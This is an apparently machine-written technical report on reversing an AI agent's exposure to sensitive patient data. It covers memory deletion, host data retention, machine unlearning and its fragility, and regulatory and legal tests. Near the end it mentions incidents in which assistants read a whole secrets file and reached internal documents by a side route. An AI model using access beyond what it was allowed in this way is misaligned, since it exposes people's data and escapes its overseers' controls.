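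Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, tested whether deleted facts could resurface. They designed 456 secrets and buried them in conversations averaging 2,893 turns. Each secret had a disclosure, D, made up of the messages that stated it outright. It also had a trail of ordinary messages that never stated it but implied it in combination. Call each smallest combination that implies the secret S. A set of deletions X removes the secret only if

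D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S

Deletion must remove the disclosure and break every combination. Each secret had about 16 combinations, but deleting three messages from the trail was enough on average, and deleting five was always enough.

The researchers first deleted the disclosure and everything derived from it. They then had a model choose ten more messages to delete, out of 20 found by the memory's own search. To test what remained, they asked the agent a multiple-choice question about each secret under two conditions. In one, the agent had to search its memory as usual. In the other, the researchers gave it every surviving item derived from the trail or the disclosure. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still answered correctly with four of the five memory designs tested.

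| Memory design | Disclosure deleted, usual search | Disclosure deleted, given the evidence | Ten more deleted, usual search | Ten more deleted, given the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages, word for word | 59.9% | 98.2% | 10.3% | 44.3% |
| Whole sessions, word for word | 24.3% | 98.7% | 9.9% | 56.8% |
| Messages with daily summaries | 40.1% | 93.0% | 15.8% | 71.7% |
| Rewritten narratives | 59.4% | 85.1% | 30.0% | 52.4% |

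In the first design, 44% of the secrets remained after the fuller clean-up, and a better search or a differently worded question could find them. Someone who checked by asking the agent would have concluded that about 90% were gone. The main difficulty was finding the right messages to delete. Widening the pool of candidates helped more than deleting every message in the original pool. Secrets that linked different people or organisations were especially hard to remove, because the connecting messages shared no wording with the request. In one example, a contract led to a firm, a filing to the firm's owner, and a dinner booking to the owner's spouse.

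Zhang and colleagues designed every secret to have many related clues, so these rates are too high for a typical fact. A patient's treatment does tend to leave such clues, though. If the clinic deletes "she is having chemotherapy", notes about fortnightly 90-minute visits and an anti-nausea prescription may be enough to infer it.

The software should therefore clean the clinic's store by using the exposure record rather than by searching for related notes. The exposure record lists the sessions that opened the patient record, so the software can delete every note those sessions saved and every note that later sessions derived from them. Better still, it can restore a copy of the store from before the first of those sessions, though staff would then lose any useful notes the agent had saved since.

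Both methods depend on each note keeping a link to its source, but memory systems tend to lose such details when they merge notes. In tests reported in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but dropped its source's limits on how it could be used. Storing a label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

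### Copies held by the model's host

Deleting the record from the clinic's own systems doesn't delete it from those of the company that runs the model. The table gives three companies' published terms for businesses that use their models directly. "Zero retention" is an arrangement, usually subject to approval, under which the company doesn't store prompts and replies.

| Host | Default copies | Prompt cache | Kept despite zero retention |
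|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and data from its main interface for at least 30 days | Up to 24 hours | Stored conversations and files, until the customer deletes them |
| Anthropic | Prompts and replies for up to 30 days | In memory until it expires | Flagged sessions for up to two years |
| Google | Prompts and replies for 55 days | In memory for up to 24 hours | Requests that use Google Search, for 30 days |

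The figure of 55 days comes from Google's *Abuse monitoring*. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says conversation content is not retained by default for most models, while Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* promises deletion within 30 days. The clinic should plan for the longer period. The second page also allows Anthropic to keep its safety scores for flagged chats for up to seven years, and anything a customer submits as feedback for five. If a receptionist clicks "thumbs down" on a bad answer, Anthropic could therefore keep a patient's data for five years instead of a month.

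Retention also depends on the choice of model. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required it for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Anthropic says it keeps the data for at least 30 days, and that a safety investigation or a legal duty can extend this. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a different approach, in which OpenAI's system would look for misuse across requests and send the company only a narrow safety signal, without the prompts. AWS customers can set retention to "none", and AWS then blocks any request to a model that requires retention. That setting is sensible for the clinic because a blocked request is much easier to deal with than an unwanted copy.

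Zero retention also depends on which features the agent uses. OpenAI doesn't extend it to stored conversations, and Anthropic doesn't extend it to batch jobs, uploaded files or running code on its servers. Both companies still let zero-retention customers use at least some of these features, so one changed setting in the clinic's software could start a new store of patient data. Anthropic offers a separate arrangement for American health data, which protects retained data instead of requiring immediate deletion. That arrangement excludes Anthropic's built-in tools for compaction and for clearing old tool results, so the clinic's software would have to rewind the context itself.

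Caches expire sooner, but they aren't always held only in memory. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* says that some models write encrypted cache data to disk for up to 24 hours unless the customer turns this off. Microsoft clears its ordinary caches within an hour of their last use, and its extended ones within 24 hours. OpenAI also warns that someone could submit guesses and watch which ones hit the cache, to learn whether the same text had been there before. A guess has to match a long stretch of the prompt exactly, so this would be hard to do with a whole patient record but is more realistic with a standard form that has one unknown field. Separate cache keys for each user help prevent it.

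The clinic can't check that any of these deletions happen, and a court can delay them. OpenAI promises removal within 30 days "unless we are legally required to retain" the data. These copies don't affect the agent's later output unless someone loads them into a new request or trains a model on them (covered in the next section). They can still lead to a disclosure if someone at the host reads them or an intruder steals them.

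### The clinic's own logs

The clinic has more control over its own logs, but nobody can remove a diagnosis from a log that can't be altered. The clinic's defaults avoid this problem by leaving the text out of any log that people other than A, B and C can open.

Where the clinic does need the full text, it can encrypt each session's entries with a separate key and destroy the key when the data must be deleted. *Forget the Lineage* applies this method, called cryptographic erasure, to agents' memories. Destroying the key makes backups and forgotten copies unreadable without anyone having to find them. It doesn't protect text that someone has already decrypted and saved elsewhere, so the clinic should keep the keys away from the agent and log each time a person uses one.

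## Removing data from model weights

If someone trains the agent's model on a log, the model carries what it learned into every later session, and rewinding the context window can't remove it.

### How session data reaches the weights

Session data can become training data in several ways:

- Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on selected examples. The clinic might use transcripts of successful sessions to teach its agent how the clinic books appointments.
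- Reinforcement learning has the agent attempt tasks, scores each run and adjusts the weights to make the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. If the agent opened a patient record during a run, the adjustment depends partly on that record.
- Continual updating repeats either kind of training as new logs arrive, so a record the agent opened on Monday could affect the weights by the weekend.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together Europe's privacy regulators. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) gives the example of a customer service system whose model learned from past conversations. The opinion distinguishes between using a person's data to tailor the service to them and using it to change the service for every customer. Training a shared model on the clinic's logs would do the latter.

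### Why nobody can delete one record

During training, software measures the model's error on an example and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. One example can therefore change a large share of the weights, and each weight reflects many examples. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that there is no clean way to find one example in the weights and delete it, as there is with a database entry.

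Reversing the adjustment that the record caused would not work either. Suppose a model has a single weight, w, which predicts the length of an appointment in minutes. It starts at 30, and each example x moves it halfway towards the true length:

w ← w + ½(x − w)

A 90-minute chemotherapy appointment moves w from 30 to 60. A 40-minute check-up then moves it from 60 to 50. Without the chemotherapy appointment, the check-up would have moved w from 30 to 35. Subtracting the 30 that the chemotherapy appointment added gives 20 instead of 35, because that appointment also changed the size and direction of the next adjustment. In a real model, a record can influence every later adjustment in this way.

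### How much models memorise

A model can learn from a record without being able to repeat it. Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving the model the start of a training text and checking whether it produces the rest. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) also gives a definition based on comparing models trained with and without the text. Write A(S) for a model trained on a random part S of the data, and M for how well it does on a text x:

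mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) given x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) given x ∉ S]

If both groups of models do equally well on x, they have learned it from general patterns and not from x itself.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data. The result depends heavily on how memorisation is measured. Tests that always take the model's most likely next word miss much of what repeated sampling can extract. For example, if a model produces a passage on average once in every 1,000 attempts, a single attempt will almost certainly miss it, but 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing it at least once.

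*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises research in which memorisation increased with model size and with repetition in the training data. In some cases, researchers could reconstruct nearly all of a copyrighted book from a model with public weights. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) notes that large commercial models can also reproduce training text almost word for word. The clinic's logs are probably repetitive, because the software resends a patient record with every request in a session. If each request became a training example, one session could repeat the same diagnosis dozens of times.

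A correct answer doesn't prove memorisation, though. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes ChatGPT reproducing both a Star Trek quotation, which was probably in its training data, and original prose that was not. Asking a model to repeat a text clearly doesn't show that it memorised the text, but subtler tests can go wrong in the same way. Testers should therefore run the same test on comparable text that the model never trained on. If the clinic's model says "chemotherapy" when asked about a patient with fortnightly visits, the clinic should also ask about invented patients with the same schedule.

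### Exact and approximate unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its training set. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so the same data can produce different models. Write A(D) for the distribution of models that training on data D can produce, and U for the distribution after someone trains on D and then removes the record x. Unlearning is exact if

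U = A(D without x)

Nobody could then tell from the model whether x had ever been in the data. Approximate unlearning only has to come close. In a common definition, every set of possible models G must satisfy

P(U ∈ G) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D without x) ∈ G) + δ

and the same must hold with U and A exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, removing the record afterwards makes no outcome more than about 11% likelier than it would have been if the record had never been there.

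Bogen and colleagues point out that nearly all the methods with such proofs were developed for simpler models, such as classifiers, and don't carry over easily to generative ones. Work on language models usually has a looser goal. *SHRED* (2026), for example, aims for a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the data. Researchers test this by examining the model's behavior, which can't establish that its weights have the right distribution.

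Both definitions also depend on what counts as x. If the diagnosis appears in twelve logs and the clinic removes one, even exact unlearning leaves the other eleven. Bogen and colleagues note that large training sets are rarely organised by the person the data describes. The clinic can use its exposure record to find the patient's other logs.

### Exact routes

Each exact route depends on something the developer kept or arranged before training on the record.

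| Route | What must already exist | What the developer has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | The rest of the training data | All the training |
| Returning to a checkpoint | Weights saved before the record was first used | All the training after that point |
| Discarding an adapter | A base model that never trained on the record | That adapter's training |
| Sharded training | Separate models, each trained on its own part of the data | The training of one model |

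Researchers compare other removal methods with retraining the model without the data. Retraining is often prohibitively expensive for the largest models, but if the clinic fine-tuned an existing model, it could download the original again and repeat only the fine-tuning, without the patient's logs.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from partway through training. In the appointment example, the clinic could return to w = 30 and train on the check-up again, which gives the correct 35. It would also have to restore the running averages of recent adjustments that training software often keeps, since they can contain traces of the record. Checkpoints save the most work when data arrives in order, as in weekly updates. If training goes through shuffled data three times, the record first appears, on average, halfway through the first pass, so the developer has to redo an average of five-sixths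 of the work.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the base model unchanged. If only the adapter was trained on the clinic's logs, deleting every copy of it removes everything the model learned from those logs. The agent also loses the useful lessons until the clinic trains a new adapter on the remaining logs.

Some researchers use adapters for the opposite purpose. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) adds an "unlearning adapter" to a model that has already learned the data, and trains the adapter to interfere with what the model learned. Removing the adapter restores the original computation, so the base weights must still contain the data. A product description that mentions adapters is therefore not evidence of removal unless it explains which weights were trained on the record.

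### Sharded training

*Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It works as follows:

1. The developer divides the data into shards of about the same size, with each record in exactly one shard.
2. Each shard trains its own model, and the models exchange no information during training.
3. Within a shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves the weights before adding each one.
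4. When someone uses the system, every model responds, and software combines the responses.

To remove a record, the developer deletes it from its shard and retrains that shard's model from the weights saved just before training on the record's slice. With 20 equal shards, this means retraining about one-twentieth of the system, or less if the record was in a late slice. This estimate assumes that training time is proportional to the amount of data.

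The saving shrinks quickly when several records must be deleted. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) also describes this limitation. If a patient's ten sessions are assigned at random to 20 shards, they affect about eight shards on average (20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰)). The clinic should therefore put all of a patient's sessions in the same shard.

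Using more shards reduces the computation needed to remove data. However, *DP2Unlearning* (2025) explains that the developer has to train and run a separate model for each shard, and that the combined system tends to perform worse. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that SISA handled simple tasks without losing accuracy but had to be combined with other techniques for complex ones. One such technique is to start each shard's model from one already trained on other data.

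For the clinic, that would mean one shared base model with a separate adapter for each shard. *DP2Unlearning* describes a similar system for recommendations, which retrains only the affected adapters and responds as fast as an ordinary model. However, the system generalises poorly, has difficulty with large datasets and uses a lot of memory. None of these arrangements helps with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

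### What the approximate methods optimise

When exact removal isn't possible, developers can train the model further to weaken what it learned. They usually divide the data into a forget set, which the model should unlearn, and a retain set, which helps preserve its other abilities.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the model's error on the forget set, the data to be removed. This error has no upper limit, so the process can keep damaging the model long after the model has stopped reproducing that data. Developers often add a term to the training objective to keep the error low on the retain set, the data the model should still handle well.

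Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, compares the new model with the original. Write r for the probability that the new model gives a forget-set text, divided by the probability that the original gave it. NPO minimises the average of

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive setting. This value falls as the text becomes less likely. Once r is close to zero, lowering it further barely changes the value, so the training pushes less hard and usually does less damage than gradient ascent.

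Other methods change the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes between reading a text and choosing the next word. *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) on hazardous biology and computer security. RMU disturbs these numbers at a middle layer when the model reads text from the forget set, and keeps them close to their original values for other text. Some methods instead train the model to answer "I don't know".

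More selective versions try to limit the damage. SHRED needs no retain set because it leaves alone words that are predictable from grammar and makes only the more distinctive ones less likely. In *Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) weaken the model's internal links to sensitive words earlier in the text. They argue that methods which only penalise the unwanted output can disrupt the model's language or suppress harmless knowledge. In the clinic, a model that had unlearned one patient's chemotherapy might also become worse at booking chemotherapy for other patients.

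### How researchers test them

Two benchmarks from 2024, TOFU and MUSE, shaped the early research. TOFU uses invented authors, so researchers know a model learned about them only from the test's data. MUSE uses news articles and books, and separately measures how much text the model repeats word for word and how many questions about the content it can answer. A good score on either doesn't show whether the knowledge would come back if someone changed the model slightly, so recent evaluations also test that.

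One such change is quantisation, which rounds the weights so that the model needs less memory. Developers do this routinely, without intending to recover the data. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.231 to 0.236, and the rounded version allows only multiples of 0.1. Both values become 0.2, so rounding erases the change made to remove the data. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) uses this to explain why many small changes spread across a model are fragile, and describes a method that concentrates the changes in a few layers instead.

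How much removed data returns after quantisation depends on the kind of data. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), which compared the main families of unlearning methods, found that the removal of specific content was much less stable after quantisation than the removal of hazardous knowledge. Patient records are specific content, so good results on hazardous knowledge may overstate how well these methods would remove them. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) found that quantisation could also ruin a model's general usefulness if gradient ascent or NPO was used without a term to protect that usefulness.

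Further training is a harder test of whether data has been removed. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation in which leading methods had recovery rates above 88% after further training. The paper attributes this to the methods mainly changing the strongest patterns in the model's internal representations, which are easy to change back. Its own method also changes weaker patterns. After further training, a model treated with this method answered computer security questions much less accurately than models treated with the other methods, and it remained useful for other tasks.

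*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a set of tests for models that handle both images and text, treats such a recovery as evidence that an earlier claim of success was overstated. That seems right, because a model that had lost the data could relearn it only from a source that contained it.

### The best recent results

Some new methods do much better on these tests. *RepSelect* (2026) removed hazardous biological knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with public weights. Quantisation and further training on harmless text raised the probability of correct answers by at most 0.1 points. Training on material closer to the removed knowledge recovered the most, whichever removal method was used, but RepSelect kept its advantage over the other methods across different limits on side effects.

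The results for specific content are more mixed. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) introduced the MASC method and tested it on MUSE before and after quantising the model to 4 bits per weight. Lower scores mean the model retained less.

| Test | Score after quantisation | Change from before |
|---|---|---|
| News, repeating text word for word | 5.79 | +4.69 |
| News, answering questions | 28.80 | +9.43 |
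| Books, repeating text word for word | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| Books, answering questions | 25.48 | −5.42 |

Quantising the model restored some of the removed news but none of the removed books. In both cases the model still rarely repeated the text verbatim, but it could answer a fair number of questions about it. The question-answering scores don't by themselves show that removal failed, since a model that never trained on an article may know the same facts from elsewhere. For a medical diagnosis, though, these scores matter more than verbatim repetition, because a paraphrase is as harmful as a quotation.

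A method can also resist recovery simply because it makes the model refuse too much. In the 2025 comparison of methods, one that trains the model to decline questions lost almost none of its effect under hostile prompts, but it ranked last for its balance between forgetting and usefulness.

These results make approximate unlearning worth using when a developer can't retrain, but they show only that particular recovery attempts failed on particular models. Most of those models are far smaller than the ones that run leading agents, and developers may have to handle many more deletions in practice. *MLUBench* (2026), which trains a separate adapter for each group of requests, describes handling a million requests as an open problem.

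### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that much of the confusion about unlearning arises because the word covers both removing the training data's influence from the weights (removal) and limiting what the model produces (suppression). They consider most unlearning methods for generative models to be suppression, which is more like training a model to behave well than deleting data.

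Suppressing information in a model's outputs doesn't remove it, because it may remain in the weights and affect other outputs. Even after data is removed, the model may still output the information it contained. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's data but with data from similar people. When a user supplies that person's age and address, the model correctly infers something about their health. Bogen and colleagues also cite CommonCanvas, an image model trained without unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse, which could still draw a recognisable Mickey because it had learned from people's holiday photographs.

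Even if retraining the model achieved exact unlearning, the clinic's agent could still infer chemotherapy from the pattern of a patient's visits, and E could learn the diagnosis. The write restriction must therefore still cover anything the agent reads in the current session.

The two goals can conflict. A filter that blocks a patient's diagnosis needs to recognise it, so the clinic may have to keep a copy of the information it is trying to remove. Suppressing everything related to the diagnosis would also block harmless messages about other patients.

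For many purposes, it is reasonable to leave data in the weights if nobody can extract it. Bogen and colleagues accept that suppression may be enough under some laws, and they mention a 2019 European ruling that let Google remove links from search results without deleting the underlying data. But relying on suppression requires knowing that nobody can extract the data, and the recovery results show that researchers have often been wrong about that. Suppression also doesn't resolve the patient's complaint if it is that the clinic had no right to train on the record at all.

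### What regulators accept

The EDPB's opinion takes a position between these goals. It rejects the idea that a model is automatically anonymous because its weights contain no readable records. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and regulators have to decide case by case. The organisation responsible for the model must provide enough evidence that, using reasonable means:

- nobody can extract personal data about the people in the training set from the model, and
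- the model's answers don't relate to those people.

The likelihood of obtaining the data has to be insignificant, whether or not someone is trying to obtain it. Because this standard concerns what people can get from a model, it doesn't always require exact unlearning. Exact unlearning also may not be enough to meet it, because the patient might still appear in other training data. The recovery tests are directly relevant to approximate methods, especially if the developer has released the weights and anyone can train them further.

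The opinion mentions unlearning among the measures that can reduce harm, for example when people report that a model repeats their data. If the training was unlawful, regulators can order a developer to erase part of the dataset or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model itself. In judging whether such an order is proportionate, they may consider whether the developer can fix the problem by retraining.

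Later developments have refined the test but have not settled what counts as successful unlearning. In September 2025, the EU's highest court held in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another that cannot identify anyone from it (McCann FitzGerald, *Signposts From Luxembourg*, 2026). The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) adopt this approach. The final version would replace the 2014 guidance on which the opinion's test partly relies (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026).

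Another draft from the same day covers the collection of training data from the web. The National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) describes this draft as unusually candid in acknowledging that developers can't easily make a model unlearn something today. *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle* (Mishra, 2026) reports similar doubts about a May 2026 Delhi High Court ruling that lets people ask to have personal information removed from online court records. In it, lawyers suggest that AI companies should concentrate on preventing disclosure, because they can't guarantee erasure.

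Copyright courts have also considered whether weights contain the training data. According to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, a Munich court held at first instance in November 2025 that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were copies, even though the weights stored them only as probabilities. In a case about Google's Gemini before the EU's highest court, Advocate General Szpunar, an adviser to the court, called the questions about training hypothetical because nothing suggested that Google had trained on the publisher's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). The court may therefore leave them unanswered. Neither case decides what privacy law requires.

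The draft on anonymisation matters most to the clinic before any training happens. Many software contracts let the supplier use "anonymised" customer data to improve its products. Mondaq's *Think your data is anonymous?* (2026) explains that, under the draft, a supplier working on a customer's behalf must treat data as personal if the customer can still identify the people in it. The clinic can nearly always identify its own patients, so removing their names from the logs would not let the model's host treat the logs as anonymous. The clinic should refuse such a clause for any session that has opened a patient record, because once the host has trained on the logs, only the host can carry out any exact method of removing the data.

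## How to decide whether an exposure is irreversible

When staff discover that an agent has read something sensitive, they need to work out how much of the exposure they can undo, because that determines how long to restrict the agent's writes. The clinic can restore a context window to exactly what it was before the exposure, but it may have no way to remove a record from a trained model.

US government agencies have a standard response to a similar problem. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue of safeguards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its control IR-9 covers information spillage, which happens when information ends up on a system that isn't authorised to process it. Typically, someone sent the information believing that it was less sensitive than it was. The organisation then does the following:

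- It makes particular people responsible for the response.
- It identifies exactly which information spilled.
- It alerts the right people through a channel that had no part in the spill.
- It isolates the contaminated system and eradicates the information from it.
- It looks for other systems that the information may have reached since.

Most of this carries over to agents. The separate channel is especially useful, because an agent's next session could read a leaked diagnosis if staff discussed it on a shared page. But the clinic's agent is usually authorised to open the patient record, so many exposures are not spills in NIST's sense. IR-9 also lists eradication as a step but gives no guidance for cases where it is impossible.

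### Five steps

Before investigating, the clinic should stop the data from spreading further. Rittenhouse and Johnson's guidance, as summarised by Help Net Security, calls for several measures at once, including revoking credentials, suspending sessions, blocking outgoing traffic, disabling tools and freezing the agent's state. Freezing the state also preserves evidence. If staff deleted the agent's memory first, they might never find out which sessions had used it.

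Staff can then work through five steps:

1. Establish whether the agent read the data or could only have reached it.
2. Trace every place that the data, or anything derived from it, has gone.
3. Delete each copy and check that the deletion worked.
4. Find out whether anyone outside the permitted readers received the data.
5. Make the data worthless, if that is possible.

With a leaked password, the fifth step should come first, because an intruder could use the password while staff are still looking for copies.

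### Read or only reachable

If an agent has access to 10,000 patient records but opens only one, the other 9,999 need no clean-up, because access alone is not exposure. The exposure record normally shows which items the agent opened, and all of those count as read.

The exposure record can miss a read if the agent reached the data by an unusual route. TechRadar describes a second incident that NordLayer found, in which a company's official connection appeared to keep an AI assistant out of the company's internal documentation. An employee asked whether an access token would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. A record kept at the official connection would not include that read. Staff should therefore also check the logs of the system that holds the data. If no log covers part of the period, they should assume the agent read everything it could have reached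 during that time.

### Tracing and deleting copies

The standard American guidance on erasing data, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, July 2025 draft), covers storage devices. It assumes that an organisation can identify where its information is, and warns that one that can't will probably lose control of some devices that hold sensitive data. For an agent, this assumption is the hardest part of the guidance to satisfy, because one record can turn into a summary, a draft letter, a booking and a sub-agent's instructions within an hour. If the exposure record doesn't link these to their source, staff have to assume that anything the agent wrote in that session may contain the data.

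Sanitisation means making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort", a definition that NIST's announcement of the final *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) repeats. The draft describes three methods:

- Clearing protects against simple recovery through the same interface that an ordinary user has.
- Purging makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, while leaving the device potentially reusable.
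- Destroying gives the same protection as purging and also makes the device unusable for storage.

The idea of a level of effort is useful for model weights. Someone using a hosted model can only send it questions, but someone who has the weights can also round them or train the model further. Both methods have recovered data that approximate unlearning seemed to have removed. An unlearned model could therefore be safe enough to host but not to publish.

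According to the draft, staff who can't remove only the sensitive data from a device may have to erase all the user's data on it. For an agent, the equivalent is restoring a whole memory store or discarding a whole adapter. The draft's guidance on cloud storage also applies to agents. Customers can't touch the physical disks, so destroying the encryption key may be the only workable method, and the draft advises organisations to understand their options before they store anything sensitive there.

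The guidance works less well where data has changed form. Erasing a disk removes its contents but has no effect on a note that the agent wrote elsewhere after reading the disk. Staff have to repeat the procedure for each item derived from the data.

Checking a deletion also takes more than a success message. NIST describes validation as determining how effective the sanitisation was. Blancco, which sells erasure software, contrasts this with verification, which confirms only that the operation finished. A "deleted" response from a memory store is verification. To validate the deletion, the clinic would have to search the index, the history table, the backups and the notes derived from the deleted one.

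The clinic can't delete the copies held by the company that hosts its model, so it has to wait for the retention period to end. Those copies don't make the exposure irreversible as long as nobody feeds them back to the agent or trains a model on them.

### Who received the data

For a clinic in the United States, federal law already sets a test for the fourth step. Under the rules in eCFR's *§ 164.402 Definitions*, part of the regulations that implement the health-privacy law HIPAA, any use or disclosure of health information that the privacy rules don't permit is presumed to be a breach. The clinic can rebut this by demonstrating a low probability that someone has compromised the information. Its assessment must cover at least four factors:

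- It must consider the nature and extent of the information, including how easily someone could identify the patient from it.
- It must consider who received or used the information without authorisation.
- It must establish whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it.
- It must consider how far the clinic has reduced the risk.

There are also three exclusions. The first covers honest mistakes by staff acting within their authority, and the second covers honest mistakes between colleagues who are both authorised to access health information. Both apply only if nobody then misuses the information. The third applies if the clinic believes in good faith that the recipient could not reasonably have retained the information. All three were written with people in mind, so a lawyer would need to advise on whether they cover an email composed by an agent.

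The third exclusion rarely applies to an agent, because the agent retains the record until someone removes it. The third factor also needs care, because a log showing that no person opened a file doesn't prove that no model received it.

The presumption is the most useful part of the test for the clinic to borrow, because it makes missing evidence a reason for caution. But the test judges one past event, while an exposed agent can keep producing text from the same data. If the agent's email about chemotherapy bounces before anyone receives it, the clinic may be able to show a low probability of compromise, but the diagnosis is still in the context window, so the write restriction has to continue.

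The reverse can also happen. If E has read the email, rewinding the session undoes the agent's exposure but not the disclosure, because E remembers the contents. Staff should record separately whether each was undone, since the agent's exposure determines what it may write and the disclosure determines whom the clinic has to notify.

### Making the data worthless

Some data, such as a password, is sensitive only while it works. Once a service stops accepting the password, any remaining copies matter little. Staff have to confirm that the old password fails, since issuing a new one doesn't always disable the old one. Other data loses its sensitivity with time. For example, quarterly sales figures stop being secret when the company publishes them.

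A diagnosis stays true and sensitive, and the clinic cannot replace a patient's date of birth or family history. For this kind of data, whether the exposure can be reversed depends entirely on the deletions in the third step.

### Four outcomes

The steps lead to one of four outcomes, and each has its own restriction.

| Outcome | When it applies | How long the write restriction lasts |
|---|---|---|
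| Undone by a reset | The data reached only the context window and other state that the software can restore | Until the session ends or the software rewinds it |
| Undone by clean-up | The data also reached a memory store or files, and staff have deleted every copy and validated the deletion | It follows the memory store, applying to each session that reads the data, until the clean-up is complete |
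| Neutralised | Copies may remain, but the data is now worthless | Until the old secret stops working |
| Irreversible | Nobody can show that every copy able to affect the agent has gone, and the data is still sensitive | It stays with the model, or with whatever else holds the copy |

If the data is in the model's weights, the restriction has to apply from the first request of every session. The permitted-readers rule can handle this if the model itself has a label. P contains everyone at the start of a session with an ordinary model, but a session with a model trained on patient records would start with P = {A, B, C}, so it could never write freely to D or E, even if it opened only the staff schedule.

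Staff should judge each item separately, because a single read can expose some items reversibly and others irreversibly. If a configuration file holds a password and a list of employees' home addresses, the company can change the password but not the addresses. If an item has gone to several places, staff should judge it by the place that is hardest to remove it from.

An outcome can also change. An exposure that a reset would have undone becomes irreversible if someone trains a model on the session's transcript and publishes the model. The clinic might also have to treat an exposure as irreversible because it can't find an old backup, then reclassify the exposure as reversible once staff find and delete the backup.

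### How courts restrict exposed lawyers

American courts have to make similar decisions about people, who can't be made to forget what they have read. *In re Deutsche Bank* (Federal Circuit, 2010) arose from a lawsuit in which a company called Island sued Deutsche Bank and another firm over three patents on financial deposit-sweep services. Island also had 19 related patent applications pending. Its lawyers would read the defendants' confidential documents during the lawsuit, and what they learned could influence how they drafted those applications.

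The defendants therefore asked for a prosecution bar. ("Prosecuting" a patent means applying for one and arguing for it at the patent office.) The bar would stop anyone who read the marked documents from working on patent applications on sweep services during the lawsuit and for a limited time afterwards. The lower court agreed but exempted Island's lead lawyer, Charles Macedo.

The appeal court accepted that a lawyer can leak information despite rigorous efforts to protect it. It quoted an earlier judgment that it is "very difficult for the human mind to compartmentalize and selectively suppress information once learned". Anyone who wants a bar must show that four features of it reasonably reflect the risk:

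- the information that triggers it
- the activities it prohibits
- how long it lasts
- the subject matter it covers

Anyone seeking an exemption must justify it for each lawyer. The lawyer's patent work must be unlikely to involve competitive decisions related to the lawsuit, and the harm from restricting the client's choice of lawyer must outweigh the harm that inadvertent use would do to the other side. The court told the lower court to reconsider Macedo's exemption under this standard.

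The four features make a good checklist for restricting an agent. The court said ordinary financial data would not normally trigger a bar, because it has little bearing on a patent application. Similarly, a model trained only on the staff schedule needs no restriction on writing to staff. The court also thought lawyers who only file paperwork or assign staff might deserve an exemption. A clinic could likewise keep using an exposed model for work that only A, B and C will see.

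A prosecution bar can cover one subject because lawyers can generally recognise when their work touches it. But software can't reliably tell whether a model's text draws on a diagnosis, so the clinic should instead restrict who the agent can write to.

The two restrictions should also differ in duration. While Macedo's exemption was in dispute, an interim order made him choose between not reading the documents and accepting a bar for the length of the case plus one year. A lawyer still remembers the documents after that year, so a fixed limit makes sense only if the information loses most of its value by then. The clinic's restriction on patient data shouldn't have an expiry date.

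The last difference is who bears the burden of proof. A court puts it on whoever wants the restriction, and the District of Delaware still cited the 2010 decision for that rule in an opinion that set a January 2026 deadline. The rule is reasonable when the restriction deprives a client of its chosen lawyer. The clinic loses much less if an agent has to wait for approval, so for patient data it should follow the HIPAA rule and put the burden on whoever wants to lift the restriction.

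When people see information they were not authorised to see, NIST recommends in IR-9 making sure they know the rules for that information and the restrictions that now apply to them. This is sensible for E, but instructions alone are not enough for the agent.

### A key in a configuration file

In NordLayer's first incident, described earlier, the coding assistant needed one access token but read a whole file of passwords in ten sessions. The engineer's employer could apply the procedure as follows.

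1. The assistant read every secret in the file and later fetched all the computer's environment variables, so the company has to deal with all of those secrets and not only the token.
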